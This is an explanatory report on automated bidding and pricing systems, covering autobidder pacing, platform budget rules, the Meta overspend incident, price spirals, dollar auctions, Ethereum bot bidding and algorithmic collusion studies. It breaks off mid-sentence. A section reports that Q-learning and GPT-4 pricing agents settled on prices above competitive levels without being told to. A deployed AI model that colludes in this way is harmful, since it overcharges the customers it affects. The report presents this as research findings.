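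Step 5 contains the raise rule. *Feedback Control for Small Budget Pacing* (Apparaju, Niu and Qi, 2025) describes the version used at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. The software scales the multiplier by 1 plus a small step if a campaign has spent less than planned, and by 1 minus the step if it has spent too much.

If the step is 10% and the lamp shop spent only $3 of the $5 it planned for the last hour, the multiplier rises from 0.6 to 0.66, and the bid for the same click rises from $0.30 to $0.33. Six such hours in a row would take the multiplier to 1.06, but Snap's rule caps it at 1, so the bid stops at $0.50.

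Spending may have been slow because the bids were too low, or because it was 3 a.m. and few people were online. If few people were online, the autobidder starts the morning bidding $0.50 instead of $0.30. It pays no more for the clicks it would have won anyway, because rivals' bids set those prices. But it also buys clicks that cost between $0.30 and $0.50, and may run out of money by lunchtime.

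### Why an autobidder spends up to its target

With its multiplier limited to 1, the shop never bids more than a click is worth at the target cost. Autobidders that aim for an average return often have no such limit. *GSP Autobidding Equilibria with Few Advertisers or Slots* (2026) models an autobidder with only a budget as unable to raise its multiplier above 1, but one with a return target must raise its multiplier to the maximum the system allows whenever it gets more value than it pays for.

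*Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four ad spaces, shown here in dollars. The autobidder has to maximize the total value it gets without paying more than that total.

| Ad space | Value to the advertiser | Highest rival bid | Bid at multiplier 1 | Bid at multiplier 7/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3 | $2 | $3.00 | $3.50 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $5.00 | $5.83 |
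| C | $7 | $8 | $7.00 | $8.17 |
| D | $6 | $12 | $6.00 | $7.00 |

At a multiplier of 1, the advertiser wins A and B (assuming it wins the tie) and pays $7 for $8 of value. That leaves $1 to spare, so the autobidder raises its multiplier to 7/6 and also wins C. The advertiser now pays $15 for $15 of value, which is exactly on target.

But C cost $8 and was worth $7. The autobidder used the $1 saved on A to cover the loss on C, leaving the advertiser with no gain. A ceiling on each deal would have prevented this, but a target for the average allows it.

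Advertisers have reasons to accept such a goal. Companies often fix a budget first and then want as many customers as it will buy, as *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) points out, and they can easily check whether the software met the goal. An advertiser who cares about profit should set the target well below what a sale is worth.

### Google's change in August 2026

On 17 August 2026 Google began changing how its autobidders treat campaigns whose budgets are too small to buy everything available at their targets. Some of these campaigns had been doing better than their targets. Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* gives the example of a campaign with a target of $10 per sale or other result that has been paying $5. After the change, its cost moves closer to $10 unless the advertiser lowers the target to $5. Google notified advertisers and offered a tool for lowering targets,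 but didn't lower any itself.

Google says the old behaviour was confusing because results could get worse when an advertiser raised the budget. Its *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* also says the change won't directly increase spending, since budgets still apply.

That can be true while the advertiser loses most of its profit. Suppose a lamp sale is worth $12 to the shop before advertising costs, and the shop spends its whole advertising budget of $50 a day. If advertising costs $5 per sale, the shop gets ten sales and makes a profit of $70. If it costs $10 per sale, the shop gets five sales and makes $10. Google suggests that advertisers consider raising their budgets, but at $10 per sale the shop would have to spend $350 a day to make $70 again.

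*Google's Bidding Change Proves Agentic Advertising Has An Agency Problem*, an opinion column by Toni Poulain, an executive at the advertising agency Goodway Group, argues that a target is now a price the advertiser has agreed to pay, not a ceiling that the platform will try to stay below. The column adds that Google earns more when advertisers spend more. Goodway sells the human expertise that the column recommends, but Google's own example supports the point about targets.

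Evidence on the effect is still thin. Google introduced the change over several weeks, according to PPC Land's *Google today forces overperforming CPAs up across 5 campaign types*, and one analyst advised waiting 30 to 60 days before drawing conclusions. Amsive's *Google Changed the Rules on tCPA and tROAS* reports early results from an agency's search campaigns. Campaigns limited by their budgets paid more per click, got fewer clicks and had a higher cost per sale or other result. In campaigns with money to spare, fewer clicks turned into results. These results fit what Google said would happen, but Amsive sells advice on such changes and its clients may not be typical.

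Google advises against adding bid limits just because of the update, saying they can make results less steady. An owner who needs to cap the price of each click may still want a bid limit, since the target limits only the average.

### Bids that rise and fall in cycles

Early search engines sold ad positions in first-price auctions, where each advertiser paid its own bid and could change it at any time. *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) describes bids on Overture, later part of Yahoo, that climbed in small steps, collapsed and climbed again.

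An invented example shows why. The top position brings 100 clicks and the second brings 50, and the lowest allowed bid is $0.10 per click. One advertiser values a click at $1.00 and the other at $0.80. They keep outbidding each other by a cent until the top position costs about $0.45 per click. At that price, the advertiser that values a click at $0.80 would gain $35 from either the top position or the second position at $0.10. It lowers its bid to $0.10, the other advertiser lowers its bid to $0.11 to save money, and the climb begins again.

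These bids didn't rise indefinitely, because each advertiser stopped competing for the top position when it was no longer worth the extra cost. Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated that the cycles reduced the search company's revenue. Search engines later moved to auctions in which the winner's price depends on the next bid down, so advertisers gain less by lowering a bid after a rival drops out.

### Why several autobidders may never settle down

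Autobidders can produce cycles in second-price auctions too, for a different reason. Each one reacts to the prices it pays, and its rivals' multipliers set those prices.

Suppose one advertiser values ad space A at $2 and space B at $1, and a second advertiser values them the other way round. If both multipliers are 2, each advertiser wins its favourite space for $2, pays exactly what that space is worth to it, and has no reason to change anything.

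Now suppose the first multiplier slips to 1.9 and the second rises to 2.1. The first advertiser pays $2.10 for a space worth $2, so its autobidder bids less, while the second pays $1.90, so its autobidder bids more. Both changes widen the gap between the multipliers. Eventually the second advertiser wins both spaces and pays $3 for $3 of value. The first advertiser's autobidder doesn't respond, because an advertiser that buys nothing isn't missing its target for the average.

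Paes Leme and colleagues prove that two autobidders of this kind always settle as long as their multipliers don't grow without limit. The example shows that a tiny difference at the start can change where they settle.

With three advertisers, the bids may not settle at all. In the study's example, each advertiser has a favourite space and sets the price of another advertiser's favourite. When the first advertiser bids more, the second pays more and cuts its multiplier. That makes the third's favourite cheaper, so the third bids more, which raises the first advertiser's price, and the first cuts back. Its cut then has the opposite effect on each advertiser in turn. In simulations from several random starting points, the bids always ended up in the same repeating cycle.

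In a circle of four advertisers, two ended up with high multipliers and two with low ones. In a circle of five, the bids cycled. With three linked groups of three, the bids kept moving in a pattern that never exactly repeated.

The cycles shrank when the price depended partly on the winner's own bid. In one simulated market, they stopped once the price was roughly 15% of the winner's bid plus 85% of the second-highest bid. The researchers prove that all the multipliers settle at 1 in a pure first-price auction. Bids did cycle in Overture's first-price auctions, but advertisers there cut their bids whenever they could get the same position for less, while the autobidders in the model cut theirs only when they miss their targets.

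These results show that instability is possible, but they don't measure how often it happens. The model assumes perfect predictions and the same ad spaces for sale at every moment. A cycle also differs from runaway escalation. As long as the multipliers stay within some limit, each advertiser still meets its target on average over a long enough period. But a campaign that lasts only a weekend may end during the expensive part of a cycle.

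Some results are more reassuring for autobidders whose only constraint is a budget. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) cites work by Balseiro and Gur in which bidders who adjust to their budgets do settle. It also cites a proof that a stable set of multipliers always exists in second-price auctions, although finding the set that is best for advertisers as a group, or for the seller, is computationally very hard. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026) notes that a stable outcome may exist without the bids ever reaching it.

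**Advertisers can also choose their settings to affect rivals.** In the two-advertiser example, the second could win both spaces by telling its autobidder to accept a slightly worse return for a short time. Once the gap had opened, it could restore its real target and keep both spaces.

Bidding high can also use up a rival's budget. Suppose 60 identical clicks are for sale in a day, and a rival bids $0.60 for each until its $10 runs out. If the lamp shop bids $0.25, the rival pays that price for 40 clicks and leaves 20. If the shop bids $0.50, the rival can afford only 20 and leaves 40, which the shop can buy at the next bidder's offer. The shop's $0.50 bid loses while the rival is bidding but would win if the rival stopped early, so the shop should bid that much only if a click is worth at least $0.50 to it. A rival that spreads its budget over the day is harder to exhaust because it lowers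 its bids before the money runs out.

### The night Meta's ad system overspent

Early on Sunday 23 April 2023, Meta's ad system spent many advertisers' money within a few hours at unusually high prices, often producing almost no sales. The overspending was worst from about 2 a.m. to 8 a.m. US Eastern time, mostly on Facebook, according to AdExchanger's *More Than A Bug?*.

Several firms that track advertising measured the effect on their own customers:

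- Varos had data on more than 3,000 online sellers. For about 36% of them, the price of showing an ad a thousand times at least doubled, and another third saw significant increases (CNBC's *Meta just suffered a major Facebook ad glitch that has advertisers asking* (2023)).
- Triple Whale said that ad spending in a sample of about 2,300 US shops was 147% above a typical Sunday, Silicon Republic reported.

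These customers weren't a random sample of Meta's advertisers. AdExchanger later estimated the total at tens of millions of dollars and "likely even hundreds of millions", but Meta didn't publish a figure.

One advertiser with a daily budget of $50,000 usually spent $2,000 to $3,000 on a Sunday, but one Sunday the account had spent $60,000 by 9 a.m. According to AdExchanger's *This Is What Caused Meta’s Overspending Glitch*, advertisers set budgets at 10 or 20 times a normal day's spending so that a sudden rush of profitable sales wouldn't use up the budget and stop the ads. They relied on a cost cap, a limit on what they would pay for each sale or other result, to keep spending down.

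When the cost caps failed, the budget was the only limit left, and Meta's rules at the time allowed accounts to spend up to 125% of it. A woman who sold homemade clothes usually spent $50 to $150 on a Sunday, but her budget was $10,000, and she lost $12,500. Meta stressed that accounts had stayed within the 125% rule.

**The cause is still unclear.** Meta publicly blamed a "technical issue". Its sales staff told advertisers that part of the problem was a feature that chooses whether to send people to a website or an app. Advertisers told AdExchanger that their cost caps had stopped working, but the ad firm Proxima told CNBC that companies with cost caps were unaffected. Both could be right if the caps failed only in accounts that used the faulty feature. Mobile Dev Memo's *Meta’s ad spend glitch and the risks of marketing automation* suggests that Meta may have miscalculated what its ads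 were worth to advertisers, while another specialist suspected the software that spreads budgets over the day.

Nobody outside Meta can say whether the fault began with a rule that raised bids when campaigns spent slowly. The head of Varos called the result a "bidding war for nothing". If the fault made many campaigns try to spend a day's budget at once, while few people were awake to see the ads, the campaigns would have pushed up each other's prices even if every autobidder was following its rules.

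**Refunds were slow and uneven.** On 2 May Meta said some accounts would receive compensation. Six agency executives had been told to expect half to two thirds of their spending on the day of the error back, probably as credit for more ads, according to AdExchanger's *How Meta Has (Or Hasn’t) Responded To A Major Account Overspend Error*. Meta asked advertisers for figures from earlier weeks showing what their campaigns normally spent and earned. It rejected the clothes seller's first request, and she suspected this was because she had sent only the total.

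Meta's first refunds for an overspending glitch arrived on 12 May, but the amounts were inconsistent, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted in Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending glitch*. After another Meta fault, an advertiser who said they had lost $6,000 reported a credit of about $80 while their claim was still open (Search Engine Land, *Meta apologizes after ad error causes campaigns to overspend by ‘thousands’*).

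An advertiser can limit this kind of loss by setting the daily budget at an amount it could afford to lose in one morning, even if that sometimes stops a profitable campaign early. The advertiser can raise the budget by hand on a good day.

### How far spending can exceed a daily budget

On the big ad platforms, a "daily budget" is usually an average. The next table shows what an advertiser who sets a $100 daily budget might pay. The rules come from Google's *About spending limits*, Meta's *Ad Set Budget Sharing*, OpenAI's *Daily budgets* (for ads in ChatGPT), and Amazon's *New sponsored ads daily budgeting policy and options* (2023).

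| Platform | Most in one day | Longer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Google, most campaigns | $200 | $3,040 a month |
| Meta | $175, or $210 if groups of ads share budgets | $840 a week with sharing |
| OpenAI | $200 | $700 a week |
| Amazon | $200 | Averages $100 a day over a month |

If a campaign runs past Google's limits because the system reacts too slowly, Google pays the difference. But Google's *About overdelivery and your average daily budget* explains that advertisers can't opt out of daily spending above their average budget. Campaigns billed per sale or other result have a monthly limit but no daily one.

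Google's monthly limit also stays the same if the ads run on only some days. An advertiser who runs ads on nine days a month with a daily budget of $100 might expect to pay $900, but the system can spend up to $1,800.

Lowering the budget may not stop a runaway on the same day. OpenAI bases each day's maximum on the highest budget in force at any time that day. If an advertiser cuts a $100 budget to $50 at noon, the campaign can still spend $200 before midnight. An advertiser who notices runaway spending should pause the campaign before changing the budget. To spend no more than $100 on any day, an advertiser should enter a daily budget of $50 at Google, or about $57 at Meta with budget sharing off.

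### Sellers that fit minimum prices to past bids

The winner of a second-price auction pays only what the next-highest bidder offered, which limits the risk of bidding high. That protection weakens if the seller studies a buyer's bids and then sets a minimum price, called a reserve price, just below them. The reserve price can be well above the seller's reservation price, which is the lowest price the seller would accept.

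Suppose the lamp shop regularly bids $0.50 for clicks and the next-highest bid is $0.22. Without a reserve price, the shop pays $0.22. If the seller notices the pattern and sets a reserve of $0.48, the shop pays $0.48 for the same click, and its gain from winning falls from 28 cents to 2.

When an autobidder targets an average cost, its owner can miss a rise in reserve prices. While clicks are cheap, the autobidder bids more than they are worth to win extra ones, and the seller sees those high bids. As reserve prices rise, it gives up the extra clicks, which keeps its average cost on target. The owner sees sales fall but gets no warning about prices.

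A group of US states led by Texas made a similar accusation against Google in a 2020 lawsuit. They allege that a program called Reserve Price Optimization used buyers' past bids to set higher minimum prices on Google's ad exchange, without telling the buyers. Google denies breaking the law. Minimum prices also have an ordinary purpose, since a website with only one serious bidder would otherwise sell its ad space for almost nothing.

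A buyer who can see the price of each click could test for fitted reserves. The shop could choose half its sales regions at random, bid $0.40 there instead of $0.50 for a month, and count the clicks it buys for less than $0.40 in each half. Either bid would win those clicks, so in an ordinary second-price auction the two halves should get about the same number. If the low-bidding regions get many more, the seller is probably setting prices from the shop's own bids. Rivals whose bids react to the shop's could make the result harder to interpret.

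### Snap's test of slower adjustments

The size and timing of an autobidder's adjustments matter even when its target and budget are sensible. Apparaju and colleagues at Snap tested four new versions of Snap's rule for raising bids against the existing one in live auctions. They chose campaigns with small budgets and large audiences, where a slight change in the bid multiplier causes a large change in spending.

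All four versions made larger changes when spending was further from the plan. The table shows the results relative to Snap's existing rule. Pacing error is the average percentage gap between actual and planned spending, and volatility is how much the multiplier varied.

| Version | Pacing error | Volatility | Cost of 1,000 ad views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger steps for larger errors | +88% | +133% | +1.4% |
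| The same, reacting to average spending over 20 updates | +173% | +210% | +2.3% |
| The same, averaging the multiplier over 10 updates | +70% | −3% | −1.6% |
| The same, with smaller steps | −13% | −54% | −1.1% |

The first version overreacted. It raised bids sharply when spending was low, spent far too much, cut bids sharply and started again.

Averaging recent spending to avoid reacting to noise produced the worst result. After 20 readings of slow spending, one normal reading changes only a twentieth of the average, so the rule keeps raising bids after spending has recovered and later keeps cutting them after spending has fallen too low. A parcel agent makes the same mistake if it raises its offer again before couriers have had time to answer the last one.

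Smaller steps worked best once a campaign was running steadily, but new campaigns using them took nearly half a day to reach the planned rate and badly underspent. The researchers suggested using large steps for large, lasting errors and small ones when a campaign is near the plan, but they hadn't yet tested this.

The study does not report the number of campaigns or any margins of error, and its main result, a 13% improvement, is the best of four attempts. It also describes spending under the third version as closely following the plan, which is hard to reconcile with a 70% rise in the pacing error. The large failures are probably more reliable findings than the 13% improvement.

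### DoorDash's problem with charges that arrive late

DoorDash also sells advertising, and it charges the advertiser when a customer who has clicked on an ad places an order. If the customer clicks at 8 p.m. and orders at 9 p.m., the campaign may have reached its spending goal in between. DoorDash stops showing the ads at that point, but orders from earlier clicks still add charges.

The usual remedy for underspending made this worse. If money was left near the end of the day, DoorDash's system entered every auction it could, which brought a burst of clicks followed by a burst of late charges. Large companies' campaigns overspent their goals by about 11.5% in the last week of May 2024 and by nearly 25% in the first week of June.

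Garg, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Fast Finish*, describe the company's solution. The final rush starts later for campaigns that have often overspent, and it builds up over an hour instead of starting all at once. The start time, as a fraction of the day, is

*t* = *D* × √(*R* − *R*min) + *t*min

where *R* is the campaign's past spending divided by its goal, *R*min is the lowest ratio that triggers a delay, *t*min is the earliest start, and *D* is set so that the worst overspenders start at the latest allowed time. In the paper's illustration, the rush can begin between 85% and 95% of the way through the day, and the delay applies to ratios from 1.03 to 1.50. For a campaign that usually overspends by 25%, the formula gives a start just after 10 p.m. instead of 8:24 p.m.

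DoorDash tested the change for a week by using the old method for half of each campaign's budget and the new method for the other half. Average overspending fell from 7.0% to 4.7%, and the ads ran for 45 minutes longer before reaching the goal. Among the 28 largest campaigns, overspending fell from 7.7% to 4.1%.

Comparing two halves of the same campaign is a good design because both halves advertise the same products in the same week. But Garg and colleagues, most of whom work at DoorDash, acknowledge that statistically significant results are hard to get with so few advertisers. They also tested the later start and the gradual build-up together, so the live results don't show how much each contributed.

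The new method had its own feedback loop. A later start reduced overspending, the software responded to the lower figure by moving the start earlier, and overspending returned. DoorDash now lets daily updates move the start only later, and recalculates it from scratch at longer intervals, such as once a week or every six months.

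## Judging what happens when two automated systems react to each other's prices

In the spring of 2011, two Amazon sellers were each asking more than $1.7 million for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54. The biologist Michael Eisen, whose lab wanted a copy, followed the prices and worked out that each seller's program was setting its price based on the other's.

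Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, gives both rules. Once a day the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

The prices rose by nearly 27% a day, doubling about every three days. They peaked on 18 April, when bordeebook was asking $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Under the same two rules, the price would have returned to its peak in 51 days.

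Each rule makes some sense by itself. The seller profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen suspects that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it needed a markup. But neither program seems to have factored in whether anyone was buying, so the lack of customers didn't stop the prices from rising.

### How to tell whether prices will spiral

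The same multiplication applies to any two programs that base their prices on each other's. If one sets its price at *a* times the other's, and the other then sets its price at *b* times the first's, each round multiplies both prices by *a* × *b*. Prices climb without limit if the product is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. With three programs in a circle, each round multiplies prices by the product of all three numbers.

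The test applies to buyers too, such as the two parcel agents that kept outbidding each other by 20%. A buyer might instead bid slightly below its rival, hoping to get couriers the rival doesn't need, but prices could still spiral.

| First buyer's offer | Second buyer's offer | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 20% above the second's | 20% above the first's | 1.44 |
| 10% above the second's | 5% below the first's | 1.045 |
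| 10% above the second's | 10% below the first's | 0.99 |

Even a product barely above 1 is dangerous if the programs react quickly. At 1.01, prices double in 70 days if the programs react once a day and in 70 minutes if they react once a minute.

The product of the two multipliers can be misleading on its own when a raise rule adds a fixed amount. If each buyer offers $1 more than the other, both multipliers are 1, yet the offers rise by $2 a round. If the product is below 1, the offers settle, but they may still be too high. Suppose one agent offers 90% of its rival's price plus $2, and the rival offers 50 cents more than the agent. The product is 0.9, and the offers settle at $24.50 and $25, even though sending the parcel by taxi would cost $20.

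A sensible price limit on either side is enough to end the spiral, so an owner doesn't need the rival's cooperation. If profnath's program had been capped at $200, bordeebook's would have stopped at $254.12.

Eisen found the multipliers by dividing one public price by the other. An agent that can't see its rival's rule can keep its own offer fixed for a few rounds. If the rival's offer keeps rising, something other than the agent's own increases is causing it.

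### The dollar auction, where the loser also pays

In most of the markets described so far, a losing buyer pays nothing. Stopping is much harder when losing costs money. The economist Martin Shubik published the standard example in 1971. An auctioneer sells a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay their bid and gets nothing.

Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) works through the bids. Suppose you have bid 20 cents and your rival 25. If you quit, you lose 20 cents, but if you bid 30 cents and win, you gain 70 cents. Your rival reasons the same way. When you have bid 95 cents and your rival a dollar, quitting costs you 95 cents, while winning at $1.05 costs you only 5 cents.

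Whether the bidding is at 20 cents or $5, winning with a 10-cent raise leaves you 90 cents better off than quitting, because you pay your old bid either way. The raise is worth making whenever the chance that it makes your rival quit is above 10%. So the case for one more raise never gets weaker, and the loss from quitting keeps growing, which makes people more reluctant to accept it.

Shubik ran the dollar auction at parties and wrote that total payments of three to five dollars were "not uncommon", but this is anecdotal evidence from guests in high spirits. In later theory, careful players pay less. SMU School of Economics' *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (2017), a seminar abstract, reports that no equilibrium of the original game brings in more than a dollar on average. Some auctions can still bring in much more than the average. Suppose the first bid is 5 cents, bids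 rise by 5 cents at a time, and the bidder who is behind quits one time in ten. The two bidders then pay 95 cents between them on average, but more than $3 in about 4% of auctions.

Whether escalation is rational depends partly on whether the game has an end. Shubik analyzed only a game with no fixed end because "no particular phenomenon occurs if an upper bound is introduced" (quoted in Lescanne 2018, *Bubbles are rational*). Lescanne argues that players who believe the bidding can go on forever may rationally keep raising. An automated buyer with no stopping point is in roughly that position, except that its owner has limited money.

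An ordinary bid ceiling isn't enough protection when losers also have to pay. An agent that never bids more than a dollar for a dollar bill can still lose 95 cents if it bids that much and its rival bids the full dollar. The owner therefore has to account for lost contests too. Suppose an agent wins one contest in four, each prize is worth $20, and each loss costs $3. Each win has to cover an average of $9 in losses, so the agent breaks even if it pays $11 when it wins.

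### Bots that bid for first place on Ethereum

Ethereum publicly records payments and trades in batches called blocks. When several programs try to take the same profitable trade, usually only the first transaction in line succeeds. Programs can pay a higher fee to go first, so they bid against each other.

Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues recorded these contests for nine months for *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019). In one, on 15 November 2018, somebody had offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, apparently by mistake. Whoever sold to them first would make about $267. Two bots started bidding at about 25 gwei (a small unit of Ethereum's currency) per unit of computation. In under 14 seconds, they placed 85 bids and went above 8,800 gwei.

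The block that settled the contest contained much earlier bids, from about five seconds after it began. The winner had bid 134.02 gwei and the loser 133.76. The winner paid about $5. The loser paid about $1.50, because Ethereum also charges for failed transactions, and the loser's transaction used about 30% as much computation as the winner's.

The two bots went on bidding for another eight seconds, perhaps because they hadn't yet received the block. The last bid came from the bot that had already lost. If that bid had won and used as much computation as the actual winning bid, the fee would have been about $339 for a trade worth $267. The bot would have had a net loss of $72, which is still less than the roughly $87 it would have owed if it had stuck to its previous bid and lost. Daian and colleagues compare this kind of bidding to the dollar auction.

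Some bots raised their bids on a fixed schedule, by 12.5%, 21% or 70% at a time, and ignored what their rivals did. Daian and colleagues prove that this can beat waiting for a rival's bid and then replying. It works when news of a bid takes longer to arrive than the shortest time allowed between a bot's own bids, because a bot that waits for that news always replies late.

Bidding wars were also less ruinous than this example suggests. Most opportunities attracted no competition, and the median winner kept 65% of what the trade brought in, although that figure leaves out the cost of failed attempts. Over time the bots' typical raise drifted towards 12.5%, the smallest raise that the most common Ethereum software would relay. Daian and colleagues see this as movement towards tacit cooperation, in which bots take turns raising by as little as possible and threaten to bid away the whole profit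 if a rival raises faster. They show that this cooperation can be stable. The drift alone is weak evidence that bots were cooperating, because a bot that simply wants to outbid its rival as cheaply as possible also makes the smallest raise allowed.

### What has changed in the fee rules

One remedy is to hide the bids and stop charging losers. In November 2020 the research group Flashbots published software that lets bots send sealed bids instead of raising them in public. A bot that loses the auction doesn't pay for its failed bid, so it has no loss to recover by bidding higher.

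In August 2021 Ethereum split its fee into a base fee, which the network sets and destroys, and an optional priority fee, which goes to whoever produces the block (Ethereum Improvement Proposals). Bots can still bid for position by raising the priority fee. Under a further upgrade, Ethereum's own rules would separate those who assemble blocks from those who propose them, but in late November 2026 the upgrade had no date for the main network (EconoTimes' *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026)).

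According to *Quantifying the Value of Revert Protection* (2024), many of the cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum charge losing bidders part of their fee even when their transactions fail. These networks often order transactions by priority fee.

Until July 2025, bots on Base, one of these networks, competed once every two seconds for places in a whole block. Base then split each block into ten contests of a fifth of a second. *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition* (Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili, 2026) compared 3,032 competing bots with 8,053 equally active addresses that didn't compete for position. Between June and August 2025, the bots' average priority fee fell by 0.187 gwei relative to the other group, or 59% of what the bots had been paying.

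A likely reason is that less is at stake in a shorter contest. In their model the value of a typical opportunity is

*V* = κσ²*B* + *J*

where *B* is the length of the contest, σ is how much prices fluctuate, κ is a constant for each market, and *J* is the profit from sudden price jumps, which doesn't depend on the length. Cutting *B* from two seconds to a fifth of a second removes 90% of the first part and none of the second. Bids therefore fall but don't approach zero.

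The comparison group is weak because its members paid almost no priority fees to begin with. If fees had fallen by the same percentage across the whole market, the bots' fees would have fallen by far more in gwei, and the difference would have been wrongly counted as an effect of the new rules. But price fluctuations were similar in the two months, and the bots' fees dropped when Base made the change instead of drifting down beforehand, so the direction of the effect seems fairly reliable.

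Shorter contests also make speed matter. In up to 2.7% of contested opportunities, weighted by value, a bot lost to a lower bid that had arrived earlier, so raising its own bid further would not have helped. A September 2026 vote approved priority bidding on Arbitrum One, another such network, with rounds of 125 milliseconds, adjustable between 25 and 250.

Anchuri and colleagues also work out how much to bid when losers pay a share of their bids. Suppose two bidders each make a single sealed bid, and each one's value is equally likely to fall anywhere from $0 to $20. If both bids arrive on time, their formula gives

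bid = (*v*²/40) ÷ (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *v*/20)

where *v* is the bidder's value and *c* is the share of a losing bid that the loser has to pay. A bidder with a value of $16 bids $8 if losers pay nothing, $7.44 if they pay 30%, and $6.40 if they pay everything. With one sealed bid, then, having to pay after a loss makes bidders more cautious. In an open contest the same rule gives the bidder who is behind a reason to carry on, so the danger comes from combining loser payments with the chance to raise again.

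### Does handing over the bidding help people stop?

People are more likely to continue with something after they have spent money or effort on it, even when they can't get it back. Psychologists call this the sunk-cost effect. Programs don't feel pride, so using one might seem a good way to avoid this effect.

Pay-per-bid auctions provide some field evidence. *Beating Irrationality* (Herrmann, Kundisch and Rahman, 2012) studied a German site where each bid cost €0.50, usually raised the price by one cent, and added 10 to 20 seconds to the clock. The last bidder won. In most auctions, the losers could still buy the product at a posted price, minus the bidding fees they had paid. Participants could bid by hand or use a bidding agent, after setting its number of bids and price range.

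The researchers had records of 6,995 auctions between August 2009 and May 2010. They looked for losing bidders who bought the product from the site even though its price, after the deduction, was higher than what the site paid another online shop for it. The main analysis covers 230 people, who faced this choice 3,153 times and bought 240 times.

Each extra bid raised the odds of one of these bad purchases by about 10% if placed by hand and about 5% if placed by an agent. But using an agent raised the starting odds, so agent users were slightly more likely to buy during the first 21 bids, though the chance was small for everyone. After 67 bids, the odds for people who bid by hand were more than eight times those for agent users. *Beating Irrationality* (Herrmann, Kundisch and Rahman, 2015), the published version, reports that agents reduced the sunk-cost effect by more than half.

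The finding concerns what people did after the auction and doesn't show that the agents bid sensibly. These agents couldn't escalate anyway, because each stopped after a number of bids its owner fixed in advance. People also chose whether to use an agent. The study compared the same people across auctions, which accounts for lasting differences between them, but not for the possibility that someone bids by hand when they badly want the product.

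A program can also reproduce the effect without feeling anything. If its instructions are to recover its losses, or if it compares the cost of winning with the cost of quitting as in the dollar auction, past payments make it keep bidding. The value-based rule for the parcel job avoids this because it ignores what earlier attempts cost.

### Programs that learn high prices or low bids

The two booksellers' programs followed fixed rules. Programs that learn from their profits can instead settle on prices that are steady but too high.

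Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They put two simulated sellers in the same market and let each choose repeatedly among 15 prices. Each seller remembered the last round's prices and used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much profit each action leads to. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate.

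In the main experiment, the sellers earned about 85% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made compared with ordinary competition. To find out why neither undercut the other, the researchers forced one to cut its price for a single round. The other responded by cutting its own price, and both prices rose back to the old level over the next few rounds.

Suppose each seller earns $10 a day at the high price. A seller who undercuts earns $16 on the first day but only $4 on each of the next five, while prices recover. That makes $36 over six days, compared with $60 for leaving the price alone, so each seller has a reason to keep its price high.

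These programs took an average of about 850,000 rounds to settle. That would take more than 2,300 years at one price change a day, or over a year and a half at one a minute, with the market staying the same throughout. The learning method also matters. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022) that prices came out close to the competitive level when the programs also calculated what they would have earned from the prices they didn't choose.

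Language models can arrive at high prices without the long wait. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in a similar market for 300 rounds. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price. When the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. An owner could easily change a sentence like that without expecting it to affect prices.

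Automated buyers can also keep prices low. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), Banchio and Skrzypacz let Q-learning bidders compete in repeated auctions. The bidders often settled on bids well below what the item was worth to them in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, but not in second-price auctions.

The difference comes from the incentive to avoid overbidding. In a first-price auction, a bidder does best by beating its rival by only one step, which lets both return to low bids after experimenting. In a second-price auction, a high bid costs the winner nothing extra, so bidders have no such reason to lower their bids. Bidding in first-price auctions became more competitive when the auctioneer told bidders the lowest bid that would have won.

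So two automated systems can drive prices up without limit, hold them steady at a high or low level, or make them cycle, as some autobidders do. An alarm triggered by rising offers will catch only some of these. An owner buying from two sellers that use learning programs could pay too much for years while the log shows a stable price and hardly any failures. A better check is to compare the price with the sellers' likely costs, or with what a seller outside the group charges.

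The low bids that suit buyers depend on the auction's rules and on both programs continuing to react as before. An owner who budgets from last month's low prices may therefore pay more than expected when the format changes or a new bidder arrives.

### How people compete with machines

Often only one side is automated. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played simple games of cooperation with either a person or an AI agent. Players expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person, but they cooperated with it less and took advantage of it more. Couriers may likewise have fewer scruples about holding out against an automated buyer, but the games didn't involve haggling over pay, so they are only weak evidence of this.

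A more recent experiment comes much closer to a bidding war. In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, Ferraz and Houf (2026) had 1,395 people play a version of the dollar auction online. Two players competed for 100 points by raising a shared price in steps of 5. Both paid their final bids, but only the higher bidder won the prize. Each pair played 30 rounds.

Some people played against another person. Others played against an AI trained to imitate human bidders, or one trained on the same games to favour the choices that had worked out well. Players also received different descriptions of their opponent, all of them true. Some were told exactly what they faced, some that it was one of two types, and some only that they had "an opponent". Comparing these groups can separate the effect of the description from the effect of the opponent's play.

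The descriptions changed the bidding:

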